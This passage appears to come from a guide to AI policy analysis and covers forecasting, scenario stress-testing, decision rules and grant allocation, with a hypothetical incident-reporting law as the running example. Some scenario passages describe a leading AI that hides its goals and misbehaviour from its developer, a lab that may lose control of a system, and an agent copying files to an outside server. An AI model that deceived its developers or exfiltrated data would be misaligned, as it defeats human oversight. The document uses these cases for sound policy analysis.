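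| Backfire | Will at least three of the ten largest developers have fewer people looking for incidents a year after the law starts? | 15% |

The last three are proxies, things an analyst can observe that should change with the effect itself. The number of reports would be a poor proxy, because it rises both when companies become more honest and when AI becomes more dangerous. Comparing reports with incidents that outsiders discovered avoids this ambiguity but misses any incident that no outsider found.

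The procedure is simple, and most of the work comes before the result is known:

1. Record the probability before the decision, with the date, the main reason and the choice it could affect.
2. Name the source that will settle the question, and say what happens if a condition is not met. "If the bill passes" should void the forecast when the bill fails, not count as a miss.
3. Write down a baseline, such as the share of similar bills that passed or the recent trend.
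4. Have someone other than the forecaster score the result. If it is arguable, calculate the score both ways.
5. Count the unscored forecasts as well, and give the reason for each.
6. Once a year, compare each group's stated probability with its results, and the overall score with the baseline.

Senior people may resist the first step. Tetlock told a panel at Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that prominent forecasters have little reason to give numbers, because a good score can only preserve the standing they already have. A foundation can make this step easier by keeping individual scores private and never tying them to pay. Rewarding low Brier scores would also encourage staff to choose easy questions. The score gives a forecast of a grantee's hiring date the same weight as a forecast of a law's main effect, so the log should mark which forecasts matter most.

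An AI system can provide a second forecast with little effort where confidentiality allows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results consistent with AI matching the best humans on its benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a contest last summer, but by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. However, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges, and most questions about a policy's effects are conditional.

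### Correcting the next estimate

Suppose the log contains 40 forecasts at 80%, of which 26 (65%) came true. Replacing every future 80% with 65% would put too much faith in 40 cases. A moderate correction is to add 20 imaginary forecasts at 80%, of which 16 (80%) came true. The next 80% forecast then becomes (26 + 16) / (40 + 20), or 70%. The number 20 is a judgement about how much to trust the forecaster at the start, and it matters less as real cases accumulate.

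The same method helps avoid overreacting to the results of Open Philanthropy's eight most confident forecasts, of which five (63%) came true. If their average stated confidence was about 95%, the corrected figure is (5 + 19) / (8 + 20), or 86%.

For the reporting law, the author gave an 80% chance that companies would report most of the incidents that matter and a 75% chance that the office's warnings would then lead to repairs. If the first figure is corrected to 70% and the second is left alone, the law's chance of working falls from 60% to 52.5%. With the costs and benefits given earlier, the expected gain drops from $14 million to about $10 million. The recommendation stays the same, but if a correction did reverse it, that would be a reason to check the record of past forecasts before relying on the correction.

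Corrections of this kind fix only calibration. If the law's supporters give the same 70% chance of success to measures that work and measures that fail, they can't tell the two apart by adjusting that number. They need better evidence about each measure, such as interviews with the engineers who would have to file the reports.

Dates need a different correction. The AI Futures Project recommends writing a detailed forecast, waiting, estimating how fast events are moving compared with it, and stretching or shortening the remaining timeline to match. At 65% of the expected pace, the February estimate, something the scenario placed twelve months ahead would take about eighteen. At 80%, the middle of the range Todd gave eight months later, it would take fifteen. An office that scheduled its preparations using the February estimate would have planned to be ready three months late.

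## Test proposals against several possible futures

The reporting law's value probably depends on how AI develops, but the estimates so far have treated it as fixed. If progress slows, the office may get a few dull reports a year. If AI systems soon outperform human experts, a report may arrive too late to help. The US National Academies advise decision makers to create policies that would work under a variety of technical advances and timetables. An analyst can test for this with a few written scenarios or thousands of simulated futures.

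### Five scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) writes scenarios that officials can test their plans against. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, each scored from 1 to 5 on six "critical uncertainties", the factors that GO-Science considers both most influential and hardest to predict.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
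|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The ends of each scale are plausible extremes for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means that AI is substantially better than it was in mid-2026. A high score can be bad, as with a 5 for labour displacement, which means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

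In the first two scenarios, progress slows after 2028. Slow Burn is fairly calm. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. The next two scenarios assume AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, but in Transformation Economy, two US companies dominate and unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system conceals goals its developers never intended.

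GO-Science gives no probabilities and expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios. It also leaves out any new UK government policy, so that a department can add its own and see what changes. To stress-test a policy, officials ask what in each scenario would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to start, stop or adapt today. The invented reporting law runs into different trouble in each:

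- **Slow Burn:** AI agents sometimes delete emails or fall to hijackers, but defences mostly hold. The office receives few reports that matter.
- **Open Frontier:** Businesses run their own modified copies of open models. A law that binds only developers misses incidents at the companies using them.
- **Augmented Growth:** Earlier accidents have led allied countries to agree safety standards. The office can exchange reports with its counterparts abroad, so each report protects more people.
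- **Transformation Economy:** Two companies are easy to supervise, but removing the sender's name from a report would hardly disguise which of them sent it.
- **Take-Off:** The leading AI deceives its developer so well that incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work. The developer can't report what it hasn't noticed.

Legislators could fix the Open Frontier problem by extending the duty to companies that run modified models. In Take-Off, the office would need a source of information other than the developer, so better drafting won't fix the problem.

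GO-Science recommends two further exercises. In *backcasting*, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the other, they test a plan against shocks, such as the failure of a policy everyone expected to work. For the reporting law, one shock would be a leak of the office's whole file of unpatched weaknesses.

### How 32 combinations became five

Officials see only the futures that survived an earlier selection. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* (2025) explains how the office made that selection for its first set in 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts:

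1. The team listed 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones.
2. It defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of the five, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. It compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13.
4. Experts voted on the 13 to help find five that were diverse and interesting enough.
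5. The team wrote a full narrative for each of the five.

In the third step, ruling out a single pair of outcomes, such as low capability with high use, removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties have two outcomes each and so combine in eight ways. One mistaken judgement can therefore exclude a quarter of the possible futures. The vote in the fourth step favoured varied and interesting futures, and those qualities have little to do with likelihood.

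In 2023 GO-Science also excluded largely benign scenarios, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require new policy and the scenarios included none. This approach makes sense for finding problems, but an official who used only those five scenarios could not have discovered that a burdensome law was unnecessary. The 2026 edition added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture.

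That edition also made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, bringing the total to six. Six scales of five points allow 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios leave large gaps. Take-Off, the only scenario with a 5 for capability, also has a 1 for both security and cooperation. If licensing AI developers looks good in Take-Off, an analyst can't tell whether that is because AI is advancing quickly or because it is insecure. The analyst could rewrite Take-Off with a security score of 4 and check whether licensing still looks good. GO-Science also notes that its scenarios generally assume people will use more capable AI more widely, although law, cost or culture might prevent that.

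Scenarios also go out of date quickly. GO-Science published its first set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026 because AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much since 2023.

Other scenario sets have different gaps. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) includes a future in which progress stalls, which has no counterpart in the UK set. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose the five futures in *The future of AI* partly to provoke thought. It began with 25 factors, kept nine and treated each as either happening or not, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

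The Centre for Future Generations discarded one combination, powerful open models without large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. It did not consider the combination unlikely. A ban on open models would look better than it should when tested against the remaining futures, because powerful open models appear only in futures where people misuse them. Such gaps matter more when analysts rate policies. In *AI Preparedness*, Janků, Bogerd and colleagues rated 20 options for Europe partly on how well they performed across five AI futures.

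Users can narrow a set of scenarios further. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care used only the three GO-Science scenarios with more advanced AI, because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy such AI, not whether such AI would exist. It extended the scenarios further into the future and refined them through interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The narrower set suits the department's question, but a plan that passes in all three scenarios has still not been tested against a future in which AI falls short of expectations.

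### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, starts from the policy instead of the futures. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) challenges advocates to write a plausible story in which their proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a company in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer must explain why.

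Its main example is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. The example is set in the 2027 described in *AI 2027*, where a US company called OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of Agent-4, and if it shuts the system down, it gives up its lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it does nothing to resolve this dilemma.

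The AI Futures Project accepts two replies. First, someone who mainly fears misuse by criminals may find the story implausible, and may expect courts to survive long enough to make the company pay for the damage. The project counts this as progress because the argument is now about which future is more likely. Second, supporters of liability may say that it was only meant to solve part of the problem. The project agrees that a small improvement can make a policy worth having, but asks supporters to find a story in which the improvement matters. It then asks them to consider how likely that story is and how much they had to change their usual picture of the future to reach it.

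The method changed the AI Futures Project's own plans. In its draft scenario, the US and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. A robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and much of that technology did not exist, so the project added an earlier crash programme to develop it. The finished scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario's coherence does not establish how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since discussed on a Lawfare podcast why he had already changed his estimate of that likelihood.

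A story for the reporting law might begin in March 2028, when a developer catches an AI agent copying files to an outside server. The developer reports this within 72 hours, and the office warns four other companies. One of them fixes the same security flaw a week before its own agent would have found it.

The story is less convincing once the writer checks the incentives. The first company's lawyers would rather call the event a failed test than an incident. The second company may put off the repair to protect a release date. To make the story plausible, the writer has to change the bill so that it covers internal tests and lets the office demand confirmation of repairs. The writer would not have found either problem by considering only the abstract claim that "reporting helps companies learn from each other."

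The equilibrium test has a weakness. A reader of the project's post objected that national leaders often act from ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be unrealistic. The project had already allowed for this, noting in a footnote that actors may fail to serve their own interests but that the writer should explain why.

The project acknowledges four drawbacks of the method. A story doesn't show which details the writer is sure of or which ones the argument needs, and it takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing the story can make the author more confident even while parts of it remain confused. The biggest risk, according to the project, may be *anchoring*, which means relying too heavily on one scenario when even the best guess about the future may be unlikely.

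Vividness makes anchoring worse. People tend to judge events as more likely when they are easier to imagine, which psychologists call the *simulation heuristic*. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but can only lower its probability. If a story has six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reader who finds every step convincing may still believe the whole story.

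A low figure isn't enough to reject the policy, because the policy may also help in many stories nobody wrote. The project treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement. Such a story is weak evidence on its own, since a determined advocate can find one for almost any policy. It also helps to ask an opponent of the reporting law for an equally careful story in which the law does harm, perhaps beginning with a lawyer who tells engineers to stop keeping logs.

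### Thousands of futures

Nobody can write enough scenarios to cover every combination of uncertainties. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* argues that AI governance is too complex for traditional scenario planning to find comprehensively robust policies. In *The value of scenario discovery in land-use modeling*, Engelberg writes that scenarios in urban planning have inspired people to consider several futures but have also fallen short of identifying robust policies.

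*Robust decision making* hands more of the work to a computer. Its purpose is to produce better decisions without first producing better predictions, as Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, puts it. An analysis usually goes like this:

1. Analysts and the people affected list the policies, the outcomes they care about and the quantities they are unsure of.
2. Analysts build a model that connects these and run each policy through a large number of combinations.
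3. They search the results for the conditions in which each policy fails, a step called *scenario discovery*.
4. They revise the policies to cope with those conditions and run the model again, or take the remaining trade-offs to whoever has to decide.

GO-Science gives its users scenarios at the start, whereas this analysis produces them as results. For example, it might find that licensing fails if progress is slow and the licensing office is understaffed. An official would then know to investigate the pace of progress and the office's staffing.

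In May 2025, RAND applied the method to AI in *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), which examined how governments could keep the economy growing without a sharp rise in inequality. Its model separates *horizontal automation*, in which machines take over tasks that people do, from *vertical automation*, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. Governments in the model can encourage or discourage each kind.

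Sytsma compared 81 packages of incentives and disincentives across thousands of simulated futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how much production tasks depend on one another. For each package, he measured the growth of income and inequality, how often the package achieved the desired results, and its *regret*. Regret is the gap between a package's result and that of the best package for the same future.

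All the best-performing packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whatever the objective. Whether a government should also encourage horizontal automation or restrain it depended mainly on how difficult new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help. Sytsma suggests that governments that want to maintain historical growth while managing inequality should strongly encourage vertical automation and moderately restrain horizontal automation.

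Many packages reached moderate growth, but fewer combinations of policy and technology could meet higher growth targets, even if the government accepted more inequality. A minister who promises transformative growth therefore relies on specific technical conditions that no policy in the model can guarantee.

The study doesn't forecast which future will happen, but its measure of robustness counts every simulated future equally, which implicitly gives each one the same probability. The result therefore depends on which futures the modeller simulates. Suppose a package succeeds only if automation spreads by more than 3% a year. If the modeller tests rates spaced evenly from 1% to 5%, the package succeeds in half the futures. If the range runs from 1% to 9%, the same package succeeds in three-quarters of them.

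The study also measures only economic outcomes, so a package could be robust for growth and inequality and still make a catastrophe more likely. Another RAND study, Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), handles such omissions with break-even reasoning. It compares a future built on autonomous AI agents with one in which AI remains a tool. Benefits outside the model, such as safety, would need to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a country's current annual GDP to justify forgoing the agents until 2045.

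### Three policies in three futures

The table below shows why robustness has no single meaning. Its payoffs are invented, and they measure how much better or worse each policy is than doing nothing in the same future. Licensing requires a company to get a government permit before it trains a frontier model. This is an expensive nuisance if progress slows, but it prevents a great deal of harm in a take-off.

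| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Licensing | −4 | 2 | 10 | −4 | 5 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Reporting beats doing nothing in every column, so an official can reject doing nothing without knowing any probabilities. Choosing between reporting and licensing is harder.

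One rule, *maximin*, picks the policy with the best worst result, which here is reporting, with a worst result of 1. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, says this rule often produces decisions that are too conservative. In this example, the rule doesn't count the 6 points lost by choosing reporting if there is a take-off.

*Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a policy's payoff and the best available in the same future. Reporting's largest regret is 6, because it yields 4 in a take-off when 10 was available. Licensing's is 5, because it yields −4 under slow progress when 1 was available, so the rule favours licensing. Reporting never produces a loss in the table, which makes it "low-regret" in the everyday sense the Institute for Progress seems to intend for its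 list, but the technical measure also counts missed gains.

A margin of 5 against 6 is fragile. If licensing were worth 8 in a take-off instead of 10, the largest regret for reporting would fall to 4 and the rule would choose reporting. Adding an option that nobody wants can also reverse the result. Suppose someone adds a subsidy for AI adoption, with payoffs of 3, 1 and −5. The best result under slow progress is now 3, so the regret for licensing rises to 7, while the largest regret for reporting stays at 6. The rule now chooses reporting, although the payoffs for reporting and licensing have not changed.

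The official could instead use probabilities. Call the probability of take-off *p* and split the rest evenly between slow and continued progress. The expected values are:

- Reporting: (1 − p)/2 × (1 + 3) + 4p = 2 + 2p
- Licensing: (1 − p)/2 × (−4 + 2) + 10p = −1 + 11p

Licensing and reporting are equal when 9p = 3, so licensing is better if the probability of take-off is above one-third. At 20%, reporting is better by 2.4 to 1.2, and at 50% licensing is better by 4.5 to 3.

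The official only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below one-third. Two advisers who put it at 5% and 25% should both recommend reporting, even though their forecasts are far apart. If they instead say 30% and 40%, they nearly agree about the future but should recommend different policies, so further discussion between them is worth the time.

The threshold also depends on the other two futures. If slow progress is the only alternative to take-off, the threshold rises to 5/11, or about 45%. If continued progress is the only alternative, it falls to 1/7, or about 14%. An official who drops the slow scenario, as the health department did, would switch to licensing at a much lower probability of take-off, perhaps without realising it.

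Reading the scenarios can also change the payoffs. In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, the leading AI hides its misbehaviour, so reporting might achieve nothing. Changing reporting's payoff in that scenario from 4 to 0 lowers the threshold from 33% to 23%.

A policy can also change how likely each future is. GO-Science tells users to ask whether their proposal makes a scenario more likely, but the table compares policies only within each future. Suppose take-off has a 30% chance and would, with no new policy, leave the world 20 points worse off than the other futures. With those odds, the table gives reporting 2.6 points and licensing 2.3. If licensing also lowered the chance of take-off to 20%, the avoided risk would add 2 points to its score. Its payoff within the futures would fall to 1.2, so its total would be 3.2, higher than reporting's 2.6.

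### Should scenarios have probabilities?

GO-Science chose not to give its scenarios likelihoods because it thinks that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve deep uncertainty. Lempert likewise distrusts advice built on predictions. If a department is told that Augmented Growth has a 40% chance and that every other scenario is less likely, it may plan only for Augmented Growth, even though that scenario will probably not happen.

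Leaving out probabilities also causes a problem, because the most extreme future can then determine which policy is chosen. Suppose an opponent of licensing adds a fourth scenario, in which a government uses the permits to seize control of AI and licensing scores −50 while reporting scores 0. The largest regret for licensing rises to 50, and reporting wins under minimax regret whether the scenario has a 10% chance or one in a million. An opponent could therefore defeat a policy by inventing a sufficiently terrible future. Giving the same scenario a 1% probability would instead lower the expected value of licensing by about half a point, which seems fairer.

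Assigning probabilities to these futures, however, brings back false precision. Nobody has a track record of forecasting take-offs, and even LEAP, which gives forecasts under slow and rapid progress, provides no usable probability for either scenario. In the table, a probability of 34% would favour licensing and 32% would favour reporting, but no expert can distinguish between the two figures.

Climate researchers have combined the two approaches. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 model structures from published research. Within each structure, it uses probabilities to average over uncertain quantities. It assigns no probabilities to the structures and picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 100. An AI policy analyst could similarly forecast the number of incident reports within each scenario without weighting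 the scenarios. The objection about extreme futures would still apply to the comparison across scenarios.

For the choice between reporting and licensing, the threshold is a better compromise, provided the analyst also varies the payoffs. Otherwise the analyst only replaces false precision about probabilities with false precision about payoffs, since the one-third threshold came from invented numbers. Suppose that reasonable changes to the payoffs put the threshold anywhere between 20% and 45%. An official who thinks take-off has a 5–10% chance can choose reporting with some confidence, and one who thinks it has a 60% chance can choose licensing. An official whose range is 15–50% has no robust choice between the two and should look for a third option, such as a reporting law that also builds the staff and legal powers a licensing office would need.

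## Divide a budget among interventions with uncertain effects

A foundation usually has to weigh the reporting campaign against many other proposals that would draw on the same budget. Its analysts may have estimated the effect of each. If the foundation ranks the proposals by these estimates and funds them from the top down, it will tend to fund the ones the analysts overestimated most.

### Why the highest estimate disappoints

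*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if their estimates are right on average. In its example, which the topic page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one without bias, but with a random error whose standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is 1. Since the options are worth the same, the highest estimate is the one with the largest upward error. It averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects an average gain of 0.85 and gets nothing.

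The expected disappointment gets smaller as the true values lie further apart, and this pattern still holds in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper. The disappointment is therefore largest when a funder compares many similar proposals using rough estimates, as is usual in AI policy.

The remedy, which Smith and Winkler describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to pull each estimate towards what the funder would have expected before seeing it. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. If the funder's expectations (the *prior*) and the errors both follow a bell curve, the formula is:

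adjusted value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

The weight w is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the prior's and the error's variances. A variance is the square of a standard deviation. In this invented example, grants of this type do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 3.

| Grant | Estimate | Error | Weight | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
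| X | 10 | 10 | 9 / (9 + 100) = 0.08 | 1.7 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69 | 3.1 |

The ranking reverses because the estimate for X is so noisy that it barely changes what the funder should expect, while most of Y's advantage over the average grant remains. X might still be the better grant, since it has about a one-in-three chance of being worth more than 3.1, but the funder has no good reason to count on that yet.

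The result depends on the prior. If good and bad grants differ more than the funder thought, a high estimate is more believable, and X comes out ahead once the prior's standard deviation exceeds about 6.6. The funder should therefore set the prior from the record of similar grants before reading the new estimates. To gauge the error in those estimates, it can have two analysts estimate the same grants separately. If their figures typically differ by 14, each has an error of about 10 (14 divided by √2). The true error is probably larger, because the analysts likely share some mistaken assumptions.

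### The case for hits

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued for hits-based giving. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does, and he was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the average payoff was high enough. On this view, a funder who always prefers likely successes to long shots will miss much of the good it could do.

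He could be right under a different prior. Suppose one grant in ten is a hit worth 10 and the other nine are worth nothing. The mean is still 1 and the standard deviation is still 3, but most of the value now lies in a long tail. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 raises X's chance of being a hit from 10% to about 15%, which makes it worth 1.5 on average. An estimate of 4 with an error of 2 is strong evidence that Y is not a hit, so Y's value falls to 0.1. X is now worth much more than Y, although only the shape of the prior has changed.

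This prior is extreme, because real grants also have middling results and Y's estimate looks like one. But it shows why shrinkage alone can't settle the argument. A high estimate also shrinks less under a long-tailed prior than under a bell curve. If X's estimate were 30 instead of 10, its adjusted value would be 5.8 with the long tail and 3.4 with the bell curve.

It is hard to establish whether AI policy grants have a long tail, but the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offers some striking examples. In 2019, for example, the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that planned a summer course in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

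Such stories show that hits happen, but not how often, because the letter doesn't list the small early grants that came to nothing. Some alumni would also have entered the field without MATS. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of how often hits occur in December 2016. That study should be easier now that there are ten years of grants to examine, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a hit. Grants can also have very bad effects. A reader of a later Coefficient post thought Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

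A risky but well-supported proposal can have the same headline estimate as an unsupported one. A reviewer can help tell them apart by asking why the chance of success is 10% and not 1%. A proposer with good evidence can explain the difference, and might mention a committee chair who has asked for a draft bill. A proposer who lacks evidence tends to answer that the future of humanity is at stake, but a large enough benefit can justify almost any proposal, as in the earlier break-even examples.

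Another test is how much harm a failure would do. A failed training course wastes the money, whereas a failed campaign can leave behind a bad law or an angry legislature. It also helps if early results would show whether the project is working. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, typically offered first-time grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and larger grants were possible after evidence of success. Applicants had to identify the main ways their project could fail or do harm, and rank them sensibly instead of listing every conceivable risk.

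*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces $160 million from Coefficient Giving for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The grant is 640 times the size of the first MATS grant, and the funder says it now wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. The MATS example supports making many small grants and expanding the ones that succeed. It gives much less support to a large first grant, which has to be justified by evidence about the team and its plan.

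### Spend until the next dollar does equal good

Even a funder with perfect estimates should usually split its budget among several grants, because the first million dollars given to a grant tends to do more good than the tenth. The standard rule is to *equalise marginal returns*, which means moving money between options until the next dollar would do the same amount of good in each.

Suppose that spending $x million on campaigns does 2√x units of good, and spending it on research does √x. Campaigns do twice as much good as research at every level of spending, yet a funder with $10 million should spend $8 million on campaigns and $2 million on research. This split does 7.1 units of good, compared with 6.3 if all the money goes to campaigns.

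Coefficient Giving has long worked this way, but its chief executive now sees limits to the rule. Many of its best grants were far better than the weakest ones it funded, and were possible only because staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation themselves. A funder comparing applications at the margin would never have seen these opportunities. He still values the rule because it obliges a funder to back any proposal that clears the bar, whoever thought of it, whereas funders with a grand strategy can start treating grantees like subcontractors.

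The scarce resource may also be staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient recruitment post from May 2026, predicts that a new grantmaker will move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. A funder short of staff time should compare grants by the good they do per hour of investigation. If a $1 million grant yields 3 units of good per dollar, a $10 million grant yields 2, and each takes a month to assess, the larger grant does nearly seven times as much good for the same work.

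A commenter who has evaluated grants for another funder found this hard to believe. He named five well-known organisations that he thought could each absorb another $10 million and should need little investigation. The Coefficient grantmaker replied that a shortage of grantmakers is only one reason a good group may have a funding gap. The group may be waiting for staff to look at its request, but it may also be trying to diversify its donors, or its next project may fall below Coefficient's bar.

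Coefficient Giving has responded partly by investigating faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and it approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Faster investigation can make estimates less accurate, which worsens the optimizer's curse. If it doubled the error on grant Y from 2 to 4, the grant's adjusted value would fall from 3.1 to 2.1. That may be acceptable when the alternative is leaving the money unspent for a year, but a funder that speeds up should also become more sceptical of its highest estimates.

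### The S-process

So far there has been one estimate per grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn, has a method for combining several people's estimates without averaging them. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* explains that the S stands for "simulation". A round goes roughly like this:

1. The funder chooses between four and twelve "recommenders", who read the applications.
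2. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, depending on how much money the applicant already has.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much it values letting each of them direct the next dollar.
5. Software hands out the budget in small steps. Each step goes to the recommender whom the funder currently values most, and from there to the applicant whom that recommender values most.
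6. The funder adjusts the results and has the final say.

In this invented example, two recommenders judge how much good the first, second and third million dollars would do for each applicant.

| Recommender | Reporting campaign | Research | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 5, 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Ben | −6, −6, −6 | 8, 6, 2 | 7, 4, 1 |

The funder trusts them equally and has $4 million, so they take turns allocating $1 million at a time. Ana gives the first million to the campaign (worth 9 to her). Ben gives the next to research (worth 8 to him). Ana then chooses drafting (6), because a second million for the campaign is worth only 5 to her. Ben gives the last million to research (6). If Ben went first, the campaign would end up with $2 million and research with $1 million. Using steps of $1,000, as the software has in the past, makes the order matter much less.

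Averaging the two sets of numbers would give $2 million each to research and drafting. The campaign's average is only 1.5, because Ben thinks it does harm, so it would get nothing. Under the S-process the campaign still gets money, and Ben's −6 has the same effect as a zero.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the process, by design, generally favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everyone likes. The round recommended $34.33 million. One group of recommenders accounted for about 97% of the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ovelle Bio got $667,000 although at least two recommenders wanted to publicly disendorse the grant.

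The method suits fields where a few big successes account for most of the value and an unusual idea may have one champion and many doubters. It is also prone to the optimizer's curse. If twelve recommenders judge a worthless grant with independent errors, the most enthusiastic will on average overrate it by 1.6 times the typical error. The fund offsets this a little with a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, but this recommender directed only about a tenth of the money in 2025.

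Applicants can also gain under these curves by asking for more. Suppose the first dollar to each applicant is worth 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the most the applicant could use. After receiving $500,000, an applicant who could use $1 million has a next dollar worth 5, while an equally good applicant who could use only $600,000 has one worth 1.7. Recommenders therefore need to check claims about capacity as carefully as claims about impact.

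One advantage of the curves is that they remain useful after the budget is allocated. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reran its simulation with more money and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). An extra $5 million would have given the AI evaluator METR another $220,000, and an extra $15 million would have given it $1.21 million. Other donors could use these results because by then there was more good work than the round could fund. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applicants as a recommender in 2021, but says that in 2025 many strong ones were outgrowing what the fund could support.

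### Separate budgets for different worldviews

Disagreements about AI's overall effects are harder to handle than Ana and Ben's disagreement about one campaign. One worldview holds that AI may soon cause a global catastrophe, and another that AI is an ordinary technology whose main harms are fraud and discrimination. Suppose that research on an AI treaty does 100 units of good per dollar under the catastrophe view and 1 under the ordinary view, while consumer protection does 5 under both. A funder who gives the catastrophe view only a 5% chance would expect 5.95 units per dollar from the treaty research (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1), more than the 5 from consumer protection, and would spend everything on the research.

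This calculation favors the worldview with the highest claimed stakes, almost regardless of its probability. Since 2016 Open Philanthropy has used an alternative, *worldview diversification*, which divides the budget among plausible worldviews and spends each share by that worldview's standards. The shares don't come from an expected-value calculation, and if the 100 is sound, the split wastes money. But the 100 is the least reliable number in the example, so the split protects the funder from a mistake much like choosing grant X.

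Separate budgets can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose a funder sets aside $5 million for each of two worldviews, and each budget's best grant would produce 10 units of value by that worldview's measure. A reporting campaign that costs $10 million would produce 12 units by each measure, because incident reports help against both fraud and catastrophe. Neither budget can cover the campaign alone, so the funder should allow them to be pooled.

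Fixed shares are also hard to keep. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had a main track, a "freedom" track concerned with concentrated authority and a "fairness" track concerned with people who lack power. The fund expected the freedom and fairness recommenders to direct $2–4 million each, but they directed $13.99 million and $1.8 million respectively. It noted that recommenders had often crossed the boundaries between tracks. For 2026, it again planned $2–4 million for each of these two tracks. A donor who wants to guarantee a minority view a share should make the limits binding.

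### Grants that fail together

Five grants that each have a 40% chance of success will produce two successes on average. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If they all succeed when Congress cooperates and all fail otherwise, and the chance that Congress cooperates is 40%, the chance that all five fail is 60%.

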